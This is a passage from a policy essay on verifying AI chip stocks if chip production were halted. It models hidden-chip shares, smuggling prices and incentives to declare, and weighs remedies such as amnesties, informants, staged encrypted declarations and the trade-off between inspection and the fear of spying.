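
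### A growing stock and a frozen one

If production continued and inspectors tracked every new chip, hidden chips would become a smaller share of the world's stock even if nobody found any of them. After a halt, their share would no longer shrink in this way. No study has measured this effect, so the comparison rests on a simple model.

At Epoch AI's latest growth rate, 2.6 times a year, the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every nine months. Smuggled chips made up about 3% of the stock at the end of 2025. If none of them were declared and no more were hidden, the hidden share would fall from 3% to about 0.4% after 27 months, when the stock would be eight times as large.

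If production stops instead, the hidden share stays at 3%, or rises if the declared chips wear out faster than the hidden ones. The table compares these cases with two in which some new chips escape tracking.

| What happens over 27 months | Total stock | Hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production continues, all new chips tracked | 800 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Production continues, 1% of new chips escape | 800 | 10 | 1.3% |
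| Production continues, 4% of new chips escape | 800 | 31 | 3.9% |
| Production stops, no chips fail | 100 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Production stops, only declared chips fail, 9% a year | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |

Growth in the chip stock lowers the hidden share only if new chips are tracked well. If they kept escaping at the estimated smuggling rate for 2025, about 4%, the hidden share would rise slightly and the hidden stock would grow tenfold. The effect also depends on how fast the stock grows. Epoch AI's data up to January 2026 put growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year, so it has already slowed. If it fell to 1.5 times a year, even perfect tracking would bring the hidden share down to only 1.2% after 27 months.

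Continued production leaves a smaller share of chips hidden than a halt does if less than 3% of new chips escape the count, because 3% of chips were hidden at the start. But production can only add to the number of hidden chips, so a halt is at least as good by that measure. Which measure to use depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A government worried that a rival will overtake it should care about the share. Scher and colleagues care about the number because they fear that anyone, anywhere, might build a dangerous AI.

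Old chips would also stay important after a halt. According to Epoch AI, 100,000 H100-equivalents matched the largest AI data center in September 2024. The size of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months, and by mid-2026 the same number of chips was only a seventh of it. After a halt, a hidden stock would become smaller relative to the largest site only if others combined their existing chips into larger sites.

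After a halt, chips that inspectors had tracked since manufacture would remain a small minority of the stock. If production instead continued to double the total every nine months, they would make up half of the stock nine months after tracking began and seven eighths after 27 months.

The hidden share of chips could rise or fall over time, depending on whether hidden chips fail faster than declared ones. If declared chips fail at 9% a year and hidden ones sit in a warehouse and fail at 2%, the hidden share rises from 3% to 4.3% in five years. If the hidden chips instead run hard without official repairs and fail at 15% a year, their share falls to 2.2%. Even then, about 290,000 of an initial 660,000 hidden H100-equivalents would work after five years, enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in under four months.

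A halt would give searchers one advantage, because nobody could replace the hidden chips they found with newly made ones. If they found a fifth of the remaining hidden chips every year, and no chips failed, the hidden share would fall from 3% to 1.8% in 27 months. If production continued instead and every new chip was tracked, growth in the total number of chips would cut the hidden share to 0.4% in the same 27 months without any searching. After a halt, searchers would need more than nine years to reach that level.

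## How scarcity changes the willingness to declare chips

Hidden chips would remain a threat for years after a halt, so it matters how many owners would hide theirs in the first place. The sixth premise is that states have reason to declare truthfully. An owner, whether a state or a company, gains by hiding a chip when

worth hidden − (chance of discovery × penalty) > worth declared

A chip is worth whatever its owner expects to gain from it. For a company, that is mostly rental income or the use of its own models, and for a state it may include military work. Hiding a chip avoids the agreement's limits but makes the chip harder to run. A declared chip can run openly, but inspectors monitor it and the agreement may restrict what it computes. A halt in production would change all of these factors, and some of the changes would favour declaring chips.

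### What chips have cost during shortages

Chinese buyers have already been through something like a halt. Nvidia is barred from selling them its B300, a recent Blackwell chip, so they depend on smugglers. The Supermicro charges frightened those smugglers in March 2026. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from the end of April, cites industry sources who said the price of a server with eight B300s had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million. They attributed the rise to the crackdown and strong demand from Chinese technology companies.

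By November prices had roughly tripled again. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) cited the Washington Post's finding that sellers in Shenzhen were asking even more.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Source |
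|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $570,000 | about $500,000 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | about $1 million | about $550,000 | The Standard |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | not given | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | Ferreira |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Downing's price is for a rack, which can hold more than one server, and the Shenzhen figures are asking prices. Part of the markup also pays smugglers for the risk of prison, which lawful sellers wouldn't face after a halt.

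Rents have risen even where chips are legal. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, when capacity without a long contract had sold out. In late October 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's finding that rents had risen 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100 since January. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The level of rents is less certain than the trend. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that transaction rate for mid-October, but the median advertised rate was $3.53.

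Rents rose this much while factories were making more chips every quarter. Stopping production would presumably raise them further, unless the agreement also reduced demand. If it banned large training runs, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would, the companies that train the biggest models would need fewer chips, which would reduce the scarcity.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden chip is worth $60,000 to its owner, close to the American price of one B300. A declared chip is worth a quarter less, or $45,000, because the agreement forbids some uses. Inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a hidden chip, and an owner they catch loses the chip and pays a $100,000 fine. The expected penalty is 10% of $160,000, or $16,000, which is more than the $15,000 gained by hiding the chip, so the owner declares it.

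If a shortage then makes every chip worth five times as much, the owner gains $75,000 by hiding one. The expected penalty rises only to $40,000, because the fine stays the same, so the owner hides the chip. The table adds two variations on the shortage, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Case | Worth hidden | Worth declared | Expected penalty | Net gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 60 | 45 | 16 | −1 |
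| Chips worth five times as much | 300 | 225 | 40 | +35 |
| The same, but a hidden chip can run only half the time | 150 | 225 | 25 | −100 |
| The same, but a caught owner also loses two declared chips | 300 | 225 | 85 | −10 |

When a shortage raises chip prices, confiscation becomes a larger penalty because the lost chip is worth more too. If confiscation were the only penalty, the price would not matter, and an owner would hide a chip whenever the share of its value lost by declaring it (here 25%) exceeded the chance of discovery. A fixed fine deters hiding only while chips are cheap. An agreement written before a halt should therefore set penalties in chips or computing capacity, because penalties set in dollars would deter less as chip prices rose.

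At the higher price and with the original penalty, the owner would declare only if the chance of discovery were at least 19%. The 25% chance that Epoch AI assumed for smuggling would be enough, but its low case of 10% would not. Nobody knows the chance of discovery for a government hiding its own chips.

### Other reasons to hide

A register of chip locations is also a list of targets. After a halt, the owner of a destroyed data center could not replace its chips, so attack or sabotage would do more lasting damage than it does now. Baker regards the fear of disclosing locations as manageable, because nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

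But neither superpower had to reveal where its missile submarines were at sea, so each kept a reserve that an attack could not easily reach. A complete chip register would leave no such reserve. However, a rival can already see most of the largest data centers from space, so declaring them adds little risk. The new danger would fall mainly on small sites and warehouses.

Anyone who declared a smuggled chip would be admitting to having it, and perhaps a third of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was smuggled. Owning one doesn't break Chinese law, but buyers fear American sanctions. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books for this reason. The serial numbers would also help American prosecutors start tracing who supplied the chips. Beijing might leave these chips out of its declaration just to protect those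 suppliers.

### What hiding costs

A chip shortage raises the income an owner loses by leaving chips in a warehouse. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 that runs all year brings in about $24,000 before electricity and staff costs. A state that stored 100,000 of them would give up about $2.4 billion a year.

Storing a server makes financial sense only if the owner expects its price to keep rising quickly. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Shanghai Metals Market report from around September 2026, lists one seller's offer of an H100 server for 3.4 million yuan and a top rent for that model around Shanghai of 85,000 yuan a month. A year's rent is therefore about 30% of the sale price, and an owner who stores the server loses money unless its price rises by more than that. The sale price is a single quote, and the rent is before running costs. But the price of a B300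 server in China rose by far more than 30% in 2026, so some owners might take the risk.

The reaction to the American rule on remote access suggests that commercial owners dislike leaving chips idle. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s within days of the rule taking effect. Two people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Asian data centers also tried to rent their spare capacity to American buyers. These reports cover about a week and come from a marketplace's president and unnamed people. They also don't show who bought the chips, so some could still have been hidden.

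Running hidden chips avoids the loss of income but creates evidence. The chips need electricity and technicians, and Nvidia told Reuters that it doesn't service or support diverted systems. Borrowing against the chips also creates records. GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes two restricted Blackwell systems at a data center in Shanghai. One, a rack of 72 chips, appeared in company documents as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Nobody has established how the systems got there. As chips become more valuable, companies will want to borrow more against them, which should produce more such documents, though a government that pays for its own chips doesn't need a loan.

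A state caught hiding chips could lose access to chips in other states. Going by the estimates of ChinaTalk and Epoch AI, Chinese companies rent more computing capacity in other countries than smugglers have brought into China. If China left the smuggled chips off its declaration and other states responded by ending the rentals, it would lose more capacity than it had hidden. This threat works only while China has access to those rentals. The November rule already restricts them, so the United States might have to restore some before it could threaten to end them.

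### How the rules shape the lie

Owners can declare too few chips or too many, and the terms of the agreement determine which lie benefits them. If declaring a chip means that inspectors monitor it or that its owner must destroy part of the stock, owners benefit from leaving chips out.

If an agreement gives out something in proportion to declared holdings, owners gain by declaring chips that don't exist or don't work. Suppose each country may run half the chips on its register. A country with 1,000 working chips could add 500 broken ones to its register and run 750 instead of 500. Countries would have the same incentive if governments let one fab make replacement chips and shared them out according to the registers.

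Inspectors are much better at catching overstatement than understatement, because checking a random sample of the register can reveal an invented or broken chip but not an omitted one. Negotiators might therefore prefer rules that reward declaring chips, even if some states padded their lists. But such rules favour whoever owned the most chips on the day of the halt. China would object, and every country would have a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the baseline date.

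Repairs would be a less divisive reward for declaring chips. Chipmakers could agree to service only registered chips. If that cut yearly losses from 9% to 4.5%, about 79% of the registered chips would still work after five years, compared with 62% of the hidden ones. The reward would grow every year that production stayed halted.

A government that expects monitoring to lead to cuts also has a reason to understate its first declaration, whatever the immediate benefits of declaring chips. It could not easily add the missing chips later without admitting that it had lied.

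### Governments and companies

A government's honest declaration can be incomplete if companies hide chips from it. A Chinese company that keeps Nvidia hardware off its books for fear of American sanctions would be unlikely to want it on a list that Beijing shares with Washington. During a shortage, the company might also fear that its own government would ration chips or seize them for the armed forces.

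Companies are easier to deter from hiding chips than states are. A government can search a company's offices, read its bank records and imprison its managers, and no outside authority can do the same to a major power. But a government has more reason to find hidden chips than to report them. If Chinese tax inspectors discovered 5,000 unregistered chips, Beijing could add them to the register or quietly take them over.

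The agreement could encourage reporting by promising not to treat undeclared chips as a violation if a government declares them within, say, 30 days of finding them. Governments would then have less to fear from admitting that their first list was wrong, as Syria's repeatedly was. But a government that had hidden chips itself could also use this promise, by declaring them when it thought inspectors were getting close and blaming a company.

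### Possible remedies and their costs

Declaring smuggled chips amounts to a confession. An amnesty would let holders register them without punishment during the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for the first declaration. The United States would concede the most, because it would be forgiving buyers who had evaded its export controls. It would also have to decide whether holders must name their suppliers. Requiring names would produce evidence against smugglers, but fewer holders would come forward.

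Amnesties usually also lead people to break the rules again in the hope of a second one. This would matter less after a halt, because factories would be making no new chips to divert. The danger would come earlier, while governments were still negotiating, because buyers who expected both a halt and an amnesty would smuggle in as many chips as they could before the deadline.

Rewards for informants could rise with the price of chips. A tenth of the Shenzhen asking price for one B300 server is over $300,000, which would tempt many technicians, though an owner could also afford to pay more for silence. Baker and colleagues describe programmes for narrow, confidential reports from staff and examine ways to protect informants from their own governments. Protection would be the main expense, since someone who exposed a state's secret chips would probably have to leave the country with their family.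 False reports would also be a problem, because each one sends inspectors to an innocent site, and a rival's intelligence service could plant them to get a look inside.

Inspectors from neutral countries would make visits look less like spying, but they would still see sensitive sites, and either side could recruit them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to rely less on inspectors' discretion. Rival states would jointly build a data center, which each would check, to run calculations on confidential data without revealing it. The data center was designed for checking what chips compute, but it could also compare a state's chip register with the makers' sales records and release only the serial numbers that didn't match. Both sides would have to trust the building and everything in it, and neither could use it until engineers had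 finished the work.

States could also file complete declarations at once but reveal them gradually. Each would encrypt each site's chip list with a separate key, and they would exchange the encrypted lists on the same day. Then they would take turns handing over the keys, a few sites at a time. Neither could rewrite its list after seeing its rival's, and each could reveal its most sensitive sites last.

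This method is slow. If each side opened a tenth of its sites every three months, opening them all would take two and a half years. If the agreement collapsed halfway, neither side could take back the keys it had already given, and a rival that kept the remaining files might one day break the encryption. A state could also leave chips off the encrypted list, so this method helps with the fear of attack but does little to show that the list is complete.

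### Why more assurance can make agreement harder

Most of these remedies try to give a rival more assurance without giving it more secrets. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026) that the two are hard to separate. He starts from the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors were necessary because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

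Daley writes that neither number came from a technical calculation, and such a calculation could not have settled the matter. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and ten were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. No formula can determine whether 53% is enough or whether the improvement is worth four more visits by a rival's experts.

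Daley's main example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He thinks a state that fears spying would restrict what inspectors see, which would leave doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use that doubt to demand more access, which would make the fear of spying worse. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also reveal a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records. States would have to consider what a rival might learn from the same records years later with better software.

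Daley notes that data on outages and available chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing capacity is. After a halt, a chip register updated every 90 days would also show a rival how fast that capacity was wearing out, which a government might consider as sensitive as the number of chips.

He suggests slowing the cycle rather than trying to end it. He thinks inspection systems should reveal only whether a state is complying, and the inspected state should be able to check what the systems collected. Rivals should test inspection methods together before their negotiating positions harden. He doesn't claim that this would work against a determined government, and his argument assumes that both sides want a deal. A state that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to accept monitoring. A halt might make the United States expect such a lead, because China could no longer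 catch up by buying or making more chips.

Harack and colleagues, who published their report a year before Daley's article, are more hopeful about the same trade-off. They call it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine, but think engineers can reduce it. They think states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. That would help little if a war had caused the halt and governments wanted a count within months. Baker's history of nuclear inspections offers a slower route, in which states first accept a limited system and strengthen it later, as they did with all the strongest nuclear inspection systems.

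Daley's cycle would probably be weaker for counting chips than for monitoring what they compute. An inspector who reads serial numbers learns nothing about the model that the chips are training, and after the first count, inspectors could do much of the checking with cameras at the exits. But this does not apply to searches for undeclared chips, because they would send inspectors to places that the state never listed, including military sites. Scarcity would make rivals more insistent on searching these places, since they could not make new chips to offset any hidden there.
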